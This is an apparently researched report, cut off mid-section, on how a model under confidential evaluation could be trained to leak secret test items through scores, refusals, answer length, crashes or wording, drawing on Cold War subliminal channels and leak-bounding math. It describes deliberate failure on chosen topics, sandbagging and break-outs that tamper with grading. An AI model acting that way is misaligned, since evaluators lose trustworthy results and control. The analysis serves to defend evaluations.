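# Covert channels in model weights during confidential AI evaluations

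## How a tested model could carry secret test items out of an enclave

A confidential evaluation tests an AI model without either side showing its material to the other. The tested party, a company or a state, supplies the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The evaluator supplies the test items, secret prompts or tasks that each come with an answer key or grading rule. Both go into an enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Only results of an agreed kind leave the enclave.

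The arrangement hides the weights from the evaluator and the test items from the tested party. Its weak point is the protection of the items, because the tested party made the model and could have trained it to encode information about them in its results. For instance, a pattern of wrong answers could look like ordinary error to the evaluator but let the tested party work out what the test contained. A path like this, which carries information though it wasn't designed for communication, is called a covert channel.

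### From agreed code to released results

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a full procedure and its trial on a proprietary Google DeepMind model, which followed a much smaller trial in 2024. The description below omits some of the engineering.

1. The two parties agree on the software. The central piece is the harness, which feeds the items to the model, collects and grades the answers and writes out the results. Each party reads the code, or as much of it as the other will show.
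2. One party starts an enclave, typically on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. This gives that party a single privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Both parties ask the enclave for an attestation, a signed hardware report of exactly which software it is running, and compare the report with what they expected.
4. If the two match, the tested party sends in its weights and the evaluator its items, both encrypted. Nothing runs until both have approved the code.
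5. The harness runs the test and produces the release. This term covers everything that leaves the enclave, including error messages and reports of failed runs. The parties decide beforehand whether one or both of them receive it.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation, a signed report on the code being run, as σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce). The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The nonce is a fresh random number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The signing key sits inside the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it. The hash alone shows only that some fixed program is running, so Trask and colleagues also ask for software that anyone can rebuild from public source code and get the same hash.

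The encryption depends on the same report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the service holding the key to the weights checks the attestation before sending the key in a form that only this enclave can open. *TRUCE* (2024), an earlier proposal for private benchmarking, lets both parties encrypt their material under the enclave's public key. If all of this works, the cloud company cannot read either side's secrets. According to Trask and colleagues, the only remaining assumption is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude.

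### Why evaluators keep test items secret

The most familiar reason for keeping test items secret is contamination. If the items get into training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Its creators tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private set, because the test ran through OpenAI's servers and they could not confirm what OpenAI recorded.

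Some items are also dangerous to disclose. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks may contain information that a government would not want to circulate. Secrecy can matter for the test method too, because a developer who knows the method can game the test without seeing any items. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a developer who knows that the evaluator will measure only how many true cases a classifier catches, and who can raise that figure by letting every other measure get worse. They also cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that recognized the American emissions test from steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. They argue that the company might not have been able to build software that recognized the test so precisely if it had not known the procedure in such detail.

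The corresponding trick for safety tests would be to train the model on the leaked items. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure devices that check what AI chips do, names two variants: a model that hides its true capabilities on the tested tasks, and one that behaves safely only on those tasks.

A leak of test items does more harm when the evaluator and the developer are in rival states. Scher and Thiergart expect that countries may want to evaluate each other's models, for instance to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider a rule under which frontier models must pass tests of how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction before anyone deploys them at scale (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). The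 items in such a test are themselves intelligence, because they show which attacks the evaluating state thinks feasible and how much it knows about them. An evaluator can deal with contamination by retiring each item after a single use, but a leaked item would still reveal this information.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make an evaluation less thorough. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known how the audit worked. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can instead give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it, though the evaluators might still spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. This trade-off matters for two companies that trust each other, but a state testing a rival's model would hardly rely on the rival's advice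 anyway.

### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation establishes which program ran, and it can also cover the weights. Scher and Thiergart propose hashing the weights together with the code, so that an inspector can confirm that the tested model is the one the tested party deploys. Neither the attestation nor the hash shows whether the model was trained to leak test items. Leaking weights still have a valid hash, and if the tested party also serves them to the public, that hash will match the deployed model's.

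Inspecting the weights does not help much either. The parties can read a harness line by line, but the largest models consist of hundreds of billions to a few trillion numbers, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and no known method can determine from those numbers how a model will react to every possible topic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the enclave's program to be a generic loader that all parties can audit and that runs any model it receives, regardless of its weights.

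Their long list of threats includes flaws in chips and drivers, sabotaged suppliers, broken cryptography and badly kept keys, but not weights that someone trained to leak data. The omission is reasonable for the service they describe, in which a user's data goes in and the answer returns to that user, so the model's maker never sees the output. It matters in an evaluation because the results often do reach the model's maker.

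Trask and colleagues address a related problem: a tested party may want to hide parts of its inference code, the program that turns weights and an input into an answer. They allow this if the hidden parts call only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In their own trial they could not fully enforce this condition, and the evaluator accepted that some proprietary code went uninspected. The approved list is a sound safeguard against hidden code opening a network connection, but this kind of covert channel needs no connection of its own, because the harness grades the model's answers and sends out the grades, as both parties agreed.

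Duddu and He come closer to the problem. They point out that putting a model in an enclave is not enough, because the model can still reveal sensitive inputs through its outputs. However, their adversary is a participant who sends crafted queries to a model that everyone else trusts, so they retrain the model to resist such queries and add a monitor that rewrites any output that quotes or paraphrases sensitive material. If the adversary made the weights, the retraining would need the adversary's cooperation. The monitor would also miss a wrong answer used as a code for "this item concerns power grids", because that answer neither quotes nor paraphrases the item.

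Older work on untrusted software is a better precedent. In *Ryoan*, Hunt, Zhu and colleagues built a sandbox for services that process a customer's secret data but that the customer doesn't trust. The tested party's weights are in roughly the same position. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to confine such code so that it cannot leak secrets.

### The four things a channel needs

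Suppose one state tests another's model for skill at cyberattacks. The test has 240 items in 20 numbered sections of twelve, each on one topic. The release gives the score for each section by number and does not name the topics. The model normally gets about 80% of such questions right, but the tested state has trained it to fail every item about the control systems of power grids. In the release, the model's score on section 14 is zero out of twelve. If results on the items were independent, a model with an 80% success rate would have about a four in a billion chance of scoring zero on that section. The tested state now knows that its rival's test has a section on power grids, and knows that section's length and position.

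The payload is the hidden information about the test items. The carrier is the released quantity that encodes the payload, in this case the section score. The receiver is anyone on the tested party's side who sees the release and can decode it. The channel works only if the model receives the item, its behavior can change a carrier, a receiver sees that carrier, and the model and receiver share a code fixed in advance.

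If an evaluator removes an item from the test, the model's answers cannot depend on it. This remedy is of limited use, because an evaluator who wants to know how the model handles questions about power grids has to ask it some.

An evaluator can remove the carrier by releasing nothing that depends on how the model handled those twelve items. Releasing only one total for the whole test weakens the carrier. Section 14 then removes about ten of the model's expected 192 right answers, and the tested state would find that drop hard to tell from an ordinary result because it does not know how difficult the test is. Removing the carrier completely would require a release that ignores the model's answers, which would contain no finding about the model.

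The zero in section 14 leaks information only if it reaches a receiver beyond the evaluator. The evaluator has more control here, because the parties can agree that the release goes only to the evaluator. But evaluations are usually run so that somebody can act on the results. The tested party's engineers can see a published score, and a state that tells its rival "your model failed" has disclosed part of the release.

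The code, meaning the agreed meaning of a failed section, is the least visible of the four. Without it, the receiving side would learn only that the model did badly on section 14. A code needs only one topic and one reaction, such as "if the item concerns power grids, answer wrongly." *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of hidden threats in AI agents, describes a backdoor in a model's weights as an internal conditional policy, and this rule has that form.

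The code does not have to be deliberate. A tested party that has tried its model on thousands of grid questions, and knows that the model does very badly on them, can read section 14 in the same way without training anything. Any detailed score reveals a little about the test items to people who know the model well. Training lets the tested party choose the topics that interest it and make the model's reaction stark enough to stand out from ordinary error.

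### The possible carriers

Right and wrong answers are the hardest carrier for an evaluator to give up, because the test exists to collect them. On an ordinary benchmark, the tested party has a reason not to use this carrier, since each deliberate failure lowers a score that it wants to be high. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score benefits the tested party, so the failures that carry the payload also make the model look safer. The size of the release matters a great deal for this carrier. Baker and colleagues discuss the reverse problem, in which an evaluator's questions draw out the tested party's secrets, and suggest results as small as a single "pass" or "fail". Such a limit restricts what either party can get out of the enclave.

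Refusals would hide a signal better than wrong answers, because many safety tests consist of requests that the model should refuse. The items in the Google DeepMind trial, for example, concerned weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and similar hazards. A model that refused every question about power grids would look cautious unless an evaluator compared its responses with those to equally dangerous items on other topics. If the harness reports refusals separately from wrong answers, each item has three possible outcomes in the released results instead of two, so it can carry more information.

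Output length is an attractive channel for a tested party because changing it need not affect the score. The model in the example could answer the grid questions correctly but write three times as much. A release can reveal length through the average number of words per answer, the running time or the cost of the test. Running time reflects length because language models write answers piece by piece, so longer answers take longer to compute. Even if the release omits these figures, a tested party that launched the enclave may still learn something about length, because it pays the bill and knows how long the machine ran. A single total would reveal far less than a list of lengths for each item.

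A tested model can hide test items in its choice of words if any of its own text leaves the enclave, perhaps as sample answers in an appendix or quotations in a public report. Most sentences can be worded in several equally good ways, and a model can consistently use a particular wording for a particular topic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* examines this danger for AI agents whose reports routinely leave a protected system. It finds that the channel can work where an outside observer knows the encoding, and that inspecting the language is not enough to certify that a text contains no hidden message. An evaluator who releases only numbers avoids this channel.

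A model can also leak information by causing crashes and timeouts, which are easy to overlook because people don't usually think of them as results. An answer that never ends will hit the time limit, and an answer in a format that the grading code cannot parse may stop the harness with an error. If the model does this only on grid items, the report of the failure is a carrier like any other. The people most likely to ask for that report are the tested party's engineers, who know the inference software and have a legitimate interest in getting it to work. An error message that quotes the input is worse, because it reveals the test item itself without any encoding.

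### Hardware leaks and break-outs

Enclaves can also leak secrets through the hardware they run on, without any involvement from the model. An attacker who controls the computer may infer secrets from its memory use, power draw or timing, or may extract the chip's keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that enclaves are designed to stop software attacks, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave technologies.

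Better chips would reduce those leaks but would not affect the covert channel in the release. A model could also use a leak as a covert channel. If an eavesdropper can measure how much encrypted data passes over the network, the model can signal to them by giving unusually long answers on one topic, even though nobody can read the traffic. Removing every length figure from the release would not prevent this, because the eavesdropper can infer output length from the amount of traffic.

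In a break-out, by contrast, the model acts on its surroundings by altering the harness, tampering with the grading or finding a way onto the network. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help against this, because the run would halt if the harness or weights no longer matched the attested fingerprint. That safeguard would not help in the power-grid example, where the software, weights and network connections all stay as the parties approved them.

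## A historical case: hidden messages in arms control monitoring

The United States faced a similar problem in 1978, when it was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American missiles without learning where they were. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, noticed that Soviet-built equipment could hide extra information in messages that American officials had read and found harmless. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces a line of research back to this discovery.

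### The missile plan

The plan, known as the missile shell game, called for a field of 1,000 silos, only some of which would contain missiles. Klaus Schmeh, a cryptography writer who retold Simmons's account on ScienceBlogs in 2018, says there would be 100 missiles. Trucks would travel constantly between the silos, some carrying missiles and others dummy loads, so any map of the missiles would soon be out of date. To be sure of destroying every missile, the Soviets would have had to hit all 1,000 silos.

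The same trucks would have made it easy for the United States to cheat, because the Soviets could not have told 100 missiles from 200. According to the ScienceBlogs post, the arms company TRW and the National Security Agency (NSA) therefore designed a sealed unit for each silo, with a missile sensor, a transmitter and a cryptographic module that the Soviets would build. When the Soviets sent a query, the unit would answer "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum, and the Americans would pass the answer on. The Soviets were entitled to know how many silos were full, but not which ones. More than 100 "missile" answers from the 1,000 units would mean that the United States had broken the agreement.

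The Soviets needed to know that each answer came from their own module, since the Americans could otherwise replace "missile" with "no missile". The messages therefore had to carry a digital signature, a mark that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. The Americans had to be able to read every message, because an encrypted message could contain anything, including the silo's position. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls this combination "authentication without secrecy". He calls the side whose territory is monitored the host, a term from earlier work on verifying a ban on nuclear tests.

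Cryptography with a single key cannot meet both demands, because anyone who has the key to read messages can also forge them. The host could receive the key after each message was sent, but any hidden content would already have been sent with it. Public-key cryptography solves this by using separate keys for encryption and decryption. The module encrypts with a secret key *e*, and the Americans decrypt with a key *d*, which they have from the start.

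Every genuine message also contains agreed filler, so that forgeries can be recognized. In Simmons's example, the module adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message, making 64 bits. A string the Americans made up would decrypt to a message with the right ending only about once in 65,536 tries.

### Two encodings of the same message

Simmons realized that more than one secret key might correspond to the public key *d*. Suppose the module contains two secret keys, *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *d* correctly decrypts messages encrypted with either. The module uses *e*₁ to send a hidden 0 and *e*₂ to send a hidden 1. An American official decrypts the message, finds "no missile" and the 16 zeros, and knows that the silo is empty. The receiver in Moscow also decrypts it, then encrypts the result with both keys and sees which version matches the string that arrived. The official's check doesn't reveal the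 hidden bit because the message decrypts to the same content whichever key the module used.

More secret keys allow more hidden bits. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000 (2¹⁰ is 1,024). In this first construction, hidden bits weaken authentication. If a message has *r* bits of filler and the module hides *l* bits, only *r* − *l* bits protect against forgery. Hiding ten bits in the example would leave six, so an invented message would pass about once in 64 tries. The Soviets would have learned where the missiles were but been less able to detect American fraud. The earliest channels held only a couple of bits, so a unit would have had to spread a silo's address over several answers, and the Soviets would have needed a way to tell which answers belonged together.

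It is less clear how the attack would have worked on the actual equipment. Schmeh writes on ScienceBlogs that he could not reconstruct it, partly because Simmons, writing some twenty years later, reproduced old notes that he no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers suggests that the mistake was to let the Soviets choose their own encryption method, which the Americans did in the hope of learning about Soviet cryptography. This would fit the two-key construction. According to Schmeh, the NSA thought the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. *Subliminal Channels*, a chapter of *Malicious Cryptography*, treats the missile case only as a plausibility result that depends on a carefully selected cryptosystem.

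### The prisoners' problem

Simmons wanted other researchers to think about the monitoring work while it was still classified, so he turned it into a puzzle about a jail. He presented the puzzle at a conference in 1983 and published it in *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) calls the puzzle a "ruse" to get academics to pay attention to treaty verification.

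Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds a hidden message. The warden may also forge messages, so the prisoners authenticate what they send. They must hide their plan in messages that the warden reads and approves. In the missile case, the Soviet module and Moscow are the prisoners and the United States is the warden. In a confidential AI evaluation, the evaluator would be the warden, and the prisoners would be the model and whoever receives the results on the tested party's side.

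Simmons called the hidden path a subliminal channel because it lies inside messages that the warden can read, yet the warden cannot detect it. It is a kind of covert channel that uses the freedom a cryptographic scheme leaves to the sender.

### From a couple of bits to a couple of hundred

The digital signature schemes of the 1980s gave the sender much more of this freedom. One of the two schemes in Simmons's 1985 paper was by Taher ElGamal. The signer has a secret number *u* and publishes a prime *p*, a base *w* and the value *k* = *w*ᵘ mod *p*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, computes *x* = *w*ʳ mod *p*, and finds the *y* that satisfies

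*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*), and anyone can check that *w*ᵐ equals *k*ˣ*x*ʸ mod *p*. The same message has a huge number of valid signatures, one for each suitable *r*, and the check does not depend on how the signer chose *r*. A dishonest signer can therefore use a hidden message as *r*, and a receiver who knows *u* can recover it by computing *y*⁻¹(*m* − *ux*) mod (*p* − 1).

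If *p* is *l* bits long, the signed message is 3*l* bits long. The open message uses *l* of these bits and authentication uses another *l*. This leaves *l* bits for the channel, so the hidden message can be about as long as the open one. Unlike the two-key construction, this one does not weaken protection against outsiders. The receiver must have the signer's secret key and could therefore forge the signer's messages, but this matters little if both work for the same government.

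In ElGamal's scheme, some hidden messages were also unusable and others were impractical to recover. The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American government standard, removed these limits. May (1993), in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, reposted the opening of a preprint in which Simmons called the DSA "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". The random number in a DSA signature is 160 bits long, and the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* explains that the sender can replace all 160 bits with a hidden message. If the sender first encrypts the message with a key known only to the receiver, it looks as random as an honestly chosen number.

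The preprint also describes smaller DSA channels that work without the receiver knowing the signing key. The signer can keep drawing random numbers until the signature has the desired bits in agreed positions. Sending ten bits, enough for a silo's address, would take about a thousand draws on average.

Treaty engineers were adopting the same standard at the time. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992), a Sandia paper, describes a module that uses it to sign treaty monitoring data. In 1998, Simmons wrote that the channels had grown from a couple of bits to potentially a couple of hundred bits per signature in the most popular schemes. The designers of those schemes used random numbers for good reasons unrelated to hiding messages.

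### What became of the plan

The United States never used the shell game. According to the ScienceBlogs post, Simmons said the reason was its high cost, not the flaw he had found. The abstract of his 1998 article is consistent with this. It describes a protocol that the United States "was considering adopting" and contains no claim that subliminal channels ended it.

It is also uncertain which missile the plan was for, though this does not affect the cryptography. Simmons names the Minuteman, but one of Schmeh's readers objects that the SALT II arms agreement did not require a cut in Minuteman missiles and suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman with the later MX. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article critical of American nuclear planning, does describe a "shell game" for the MX, with missiles moving on tracks between protected shelters.

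Later treaties largely avoided the problem by disclosing what had been secret. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that under some of them the two countries declared the number, types and locations of the weapons covered, and checked each other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. An evaluator who disclosed test items would lose the benefit of keeping them secret. Baker is fairly optimistic that, with enough preparation, verifying AI treaties would be no harder than verifying nuclear ones. But he is discussing rules on training large models, which inspectors would check through the chips, so his optimism does not extend to a model that handles an inspector's secrets.

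### Information barriers in warhead inspection

Inspections of nuclear warheads pose a closely related problem. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead from the radiation it gives off, but *Hardware Security at the Limit* explains that the same measurements are extremely sensitive. The proposed solution is an information barrier. Tolk's *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (2007) defines this as technology and procedures that keep classified information from the inspectors while letting them check the host's declarations. In the simplest case, a device takes the full measurement and displays only "yes" or "no".

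*Information barriers and authentication*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, sets two criteria for such a device. It must not release classified information to the inspector, and the inspector must have good reason to believe that the display matches the measurement. A host who built the whole device could make it answer "yes" to a block of lead, while an inspector who built it could make it answer "no" for every warhead with more than a certain amount of plutonium. The inspector would then learn a fact about the design from what looked like a malfunction. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) stresses that both parties need to trust the same system.

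*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the sensitive measurements and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also provides its own equipment for receiving the non-sensitive result. This is much like an enclave that runs the tested party's weights on the evaluator's items, except that the host can read the inspector's program.

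Even with readable equipment, the checks can cause friction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account of two teams that played host and inspector. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify their equipment tests. The hosts wanted an equal say, since a botched test could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' requests controlling, and when they refused them, the hosts doubted their sincerity. An evaluator who asks to examine a company's weights can expect a similar dispute.

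*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way to do routine checks without the measuring device. The host keeps encrypted records of each warhead and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Nothing built by the other side needs to go near the secret. An AI evaluator doesn't have this option, because the model has to receive the evaluator's questions to answer them.

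### How far the comparison holds

In both the missile plan and a confidential evaluation, one side supplies a component that the other cannot fully inspect. The component handles the other side's secret, and its output goes back to the side that supplied it. An evaluator worried about leaks is therefore in the position of the United States. However, the untrusted module in 1978 came from the inspecting country, whereas the untrusted weights in an AI evaluation come from the party under inspection.

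A signature scheme has a short mathematical description, so Simmons could work out how many valid signatures a message has, and from that how many bits a dishonest signer could hide. Desmedt (1988) used the same kind of analysis in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* to remove the channel. In his scheme, the warden multiplies the sender's numbers by random numbers before passing them on. The receiver can still confirm who sent the message, but any pattern the sender put into the numbers is gone, and Desmedt sketches a proof of this. The sender can still convey one bit by making the exchange break down, though the warden would notice. Desmedt also warns that the sender can hide information in the timing of messages, which needs a separate remedy.

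Trained weights cannot be analyzed in this way, because nobody can tell from them which topics would make a model fail. Desmedt's remedy would not work for scores either. The warden can scramble the random part of a signature because it means nothing to an honest receiver, but the pattern of right and wrong answers is what the evaluator wants to measure. Making the model deterministic would not be enough. A signer has no choice to make when each message has only one valid signature, but a deterministic model can still follow a rule about which questions to get wrong.

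The Americans also knew what each message should contain. In Simmons's account, the host decrypts the message and compares it with what he already knows, so information can be hidden only in the encoding. The United States would have caught a module the first time it reported a missile in an empty silo. An evaluator who sees a model fail twelve questions about power grids has no such knowledge to check the result against.

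## How many bits a test result can carry

Nobody can analyze trained weights the way Simmons analyzed signatures, but an evaluator can count the results that a test might release. That number limits how much information any model could hide in the released result, however the tested party trained it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The general problem is much older than AI evaluations. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program may be proprietary, so the customer may not be able to inspect it. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the problem of stopping such a program from passing the data to the program's owner. In a confidential evaluation, the customer is the evaluator, the owner is the tested party and the program is the model.

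Lampson distinguished leaks from bad work. A customer who gets wrong results can use them as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The distinction is less clear in an evaluation, where wrong answers may themselves carry the leaked information.

Lampson's list includes some crude ways for a program to leak data. The program could keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file or send it in a message to another program. A subtler program could encode the data by varying how heavily it uses the machine, and its owner could read the data from the speed of a second program running at the same time.

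The bill for the service is harder to deal with, because the owner has to receive a copy and the program can encode data in it. Lampson thought that a restricted form of bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take "more far-reaching measures". A test score poses much the same problem, because the tested party often has a good reason to see it and the model's behavior determines the score.

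Lampson proposed a far-reaching measure, which was to let the customer fill in the bill. The owner would publish the prices, the customer would work out the amount, and the owner could refuse the job. An evaluator cannot fill in a test score this way, because a test whose result the evaluator could work out beforehand would not be worth running. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding measure of limiting the channel's capacity, which is the largest number of bits it can carry reliably.

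### Counting the possible releases

One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number. A release that can take *N* different values therefore carries at most log₂ *N* bits per run.

*Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) gives the example of a program that checks passwords. The program reports only whether a guess was right, so it has two possible outputs and can leak at most one bit. With a random 64-bit password, it leaks far less on average, because the guess was almost certain to be wrong. It leaks a full bit only if the guess was equally likely to be right or wrong.

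*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) contains a short proof of the bound. Write *S* for the secret, *R* for the release and *H* for uncertainty measured in bits. The leak is the amount by which the release reduces uncertainty about the secret:

leak = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*R*) ≤ log₂ *N*.

The last step holds because the uncertainty of a quantity with *N* possible values is at most log₂ *N*, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely. The leak reaches the bound only if the values are equally likely and the secret completely determines the release. The proof doesn't depend on how the program works, so the bound also covers weights that nobody can interpret.

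The table applies the bound to a test of 200 items. Its figures, and those in the other worked examples about evaluations below, were calculated for this report.

| What the harness releases | Possible values | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| Pass, fail or aborted run | 3 | 1.58 |
| Total score | 201 | 7.65 |
| Ten topic scores of 20 items each | 21¹⁰ | 43.9 |
| Right or wrong for each item | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 |
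| 100 free words or tokens per item, one bit each | 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 20,000 |

Every row except the last follows from counting alone. The last row depends on an assumption about how freely a model can choose its words, and practical rates may be lower. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites fine-tuned models that hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text.

Any other information that leaves the enclave adds to these limits. If the release includes the running time in whole seconds, and a run can take up to an hour, the time alone can carry 11.8 bits, more than the total score can. An error log that names the item at which a run stopped gives a pass-or-fail test 202 possible releases, which raises its limit from 1 bit to 7.66.

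Finer grading also raises the limit. If the harness marks each answer from 0 to 100 instead of "right" or "wrong", the limit per item rises from 1 bit to 6.66 bits, and the limit for the whole test rises to about 1,330 bits.

*πCreds* (2026), a study of credentials that a model infers from private data, examines a covert channel in numeric scores. A fine-tuned model must score each input within five points of the original model's score. It hides one bit by ending its score in 0 or 5, depending on a fact about the input. Every whole number is within five points of a number ending in 0 and of another ending in 5, so the model can always do this within the permitted range. A scale from 0 to 10 would narrow the channel, as the paper notes, but the credential would then convey less detail. An evaluator who grades partial success on long tasks faces the same trade-off.

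### What a few bits can reveal

A useful payload can be small. Suppose the tested party has a list of a million candidate questions, drawn from published exams, earlier tests and its own guesses. About 20 bits are enough to identify one, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A total score, which carries 7.65 bits, could at best narrow the list to about 5,000. Ten topic scores can carry more than twice the bits needed to identify one question.

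Learning the whole test means identifying which 200 questions were chosen from a million, which takes about 2,740 bits even if their order does not matter. The 200 bits of item-by-item results fall far short, but the 20,000 bits of free text would be more than enough.

An evaluator should be careful with averages when judging such figures. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* shows that a program can leak few bits on average and still be dangerous. Smith compares two programs, which here handle a 64-bit secret number. The first releases the entire number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise releases only a 1. The second always releases the last nine bits. The first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has about one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the rest. Yet the first leaks less on average,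 about 8.2 bits compared with nine.

A model under evaluation might behave normally on almost every test and react only to one question that its maker particularly cares about. The average leak over all possible tests would be tiny, but that would not protect an evaluator whose test contained that question.

Counting possible releases avoids this mistake. Smith's risky program has more than 2⁶¹ possible outputs, so this method gives it a limit of 61 bits, ranking it correctly as the worse of the two. The count also limits how much a release can help the receiver guess the secret. A release with *N* possible values can multiply the chance of a correct first guess by at most *N*, so a bare "pass" or "fail" can at most double it.

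### One item at a time

The limits in the table would apply even to a model that read the whole test before answering. In a stateless run, the model sees each item alone and keeps no memory between items, so each answer can depend only on its own item. Lampson similarly required that a confined program preserve no information from one call to the next.

A model with access to the whole test could make its total score any number from 0 to 200 and use that number as a code. A stateless model cannot do this, because it answers each item without access to the other items or its answers to them. It can only apply one fixed rule to every item, so its total reveals a count, such as how many items concern power grids.

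Even the number of correct answers varies by chance. If a model normally gets 80% of 200 items right, its total typically moves up or down by five or six from chance alone. If the model failed every question about power grids, the test would need about 14 such questions for the expected drop to be twice that size.

An aborted run can reveal a rare topic that a total score would almost certainly conceal. Suppose the model never finishes an answer about power grids, and the harness abandons the whole run at the first timeout. A single question on the topic is then enough to change the released result. The three outcomes "pass", "fail" and "aborted" can carry at most 1.58 bits, but the receiver could still learn from an abort that the test contains at least one question about power grids.

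Item-by-item results for 200 questions carry up to 200 bits, but a stateless model can send only one bit about each item. Its rule divides the list of a million candidate questions into those it fails and those it answers normally, and each result shows which group the item belongs to. If the groups are equal, the receiver still has 500,000 candidates for each item. A model with memory could use the same 200 results together to send the exact list numbers of ten items.

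An evaluator loses this protection if the harness puts several items into one prompt, or if an AI agent keeps a notebook from one task to the next. Long tasks also weaken it, because an agent may take hundreds of steps within a single item and remember all of them, so it can choose how many steps to take. If the release gives the step count for each item, and that count can be anything up to 1,000, one item can carry about ten bits instead of one.

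### The same items, many versions

A receiver can get around the limit of one bit per item if the evaluator reuses the items. The tested party submits a series of versions, each trained to fail a different part of the candidate list, and the receiver compares the results.

For example, suppose the list has only eight candidates, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. Version A answers incorrectly when a candidate's first digit is 1, version B when the second is 1, and version C when the third is 1. If versions A and C get item 17 wrong and version B gets it right, the receiver reads 101 and knows that item 17 is candidate 5. A million candidates need 20 digits, so about 20 versions could identify every item on the list.

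No version has to store earlier results, because the receiver keeps a record of them. The evaluator makes the attack possible by reusing the items and giving them stable labels, so that "item 17" means the same question in every release. If the labels changed each time, the receiver could not match results across releases.

With 20 digits, nearly every possible number belongs to a candidate, so a question that is not on the list would usually be mistaken for one that is. Ten more versions would add ten digits, giving about a billion possible numbers, of which only a million would be in use. An unlisted question would then match a candidate about once in a thousand times. The extra digits would serve the same purpose as the 16 zeros in Simmons's example, which carried no message but showed that a message was genuine.

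Twenty versions would take years to accumulate if the evaluator tested only major releases, but much less time if it also tested every update and intermediate version. Each version would deliberately fail about half of the listed questions, which would lower the tested party's scores. A more cautious party could have each version fail only a tenth of them, but each result would then carry only about 0.47 bits, and the receiver would need at least 43 versions.

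Releasing coarser scores makes the attack much slower. Learning the whole test takes 2,740 bits, so by the limits in the table it would require at least 63 versions with ten topic scores and at least 359 with only a total score. The true numbers would be higher, because scores from stateless runs give only approximate counts. A tested party that saw only totals would probably try to learn something easier than the full list of questions.

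The limits for separate releases add up, so *k* runs carry at most *k* log₂ *N* bits. An evaluator who judges each release on its own will underestimate the leak. The total leak depends on everything the receiver has seen about the same items, including results from another evaluator's tests.

### When the model fails by accident

The model can always fail an item on purpose, for instance by giving an answer that makes no sense, but some items are too hard for it to get right. The examples so far ignore this limit and assume that the model can choose either result. When an answer is right, the receiver can be certain that the model was not trying to fail, but a wrong answer could be a signal or an ordinary mistake.

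Engineers call a channel with errors in only one direction a Z-channel. If an intended success fails with probability *p*, then according to the formula in *Two-stage coding over the Z-channel* (2020) the capacity per item is

*C* = log₂(1 + (1 − *p*) *p*^(*p*/(1 − *p*))).

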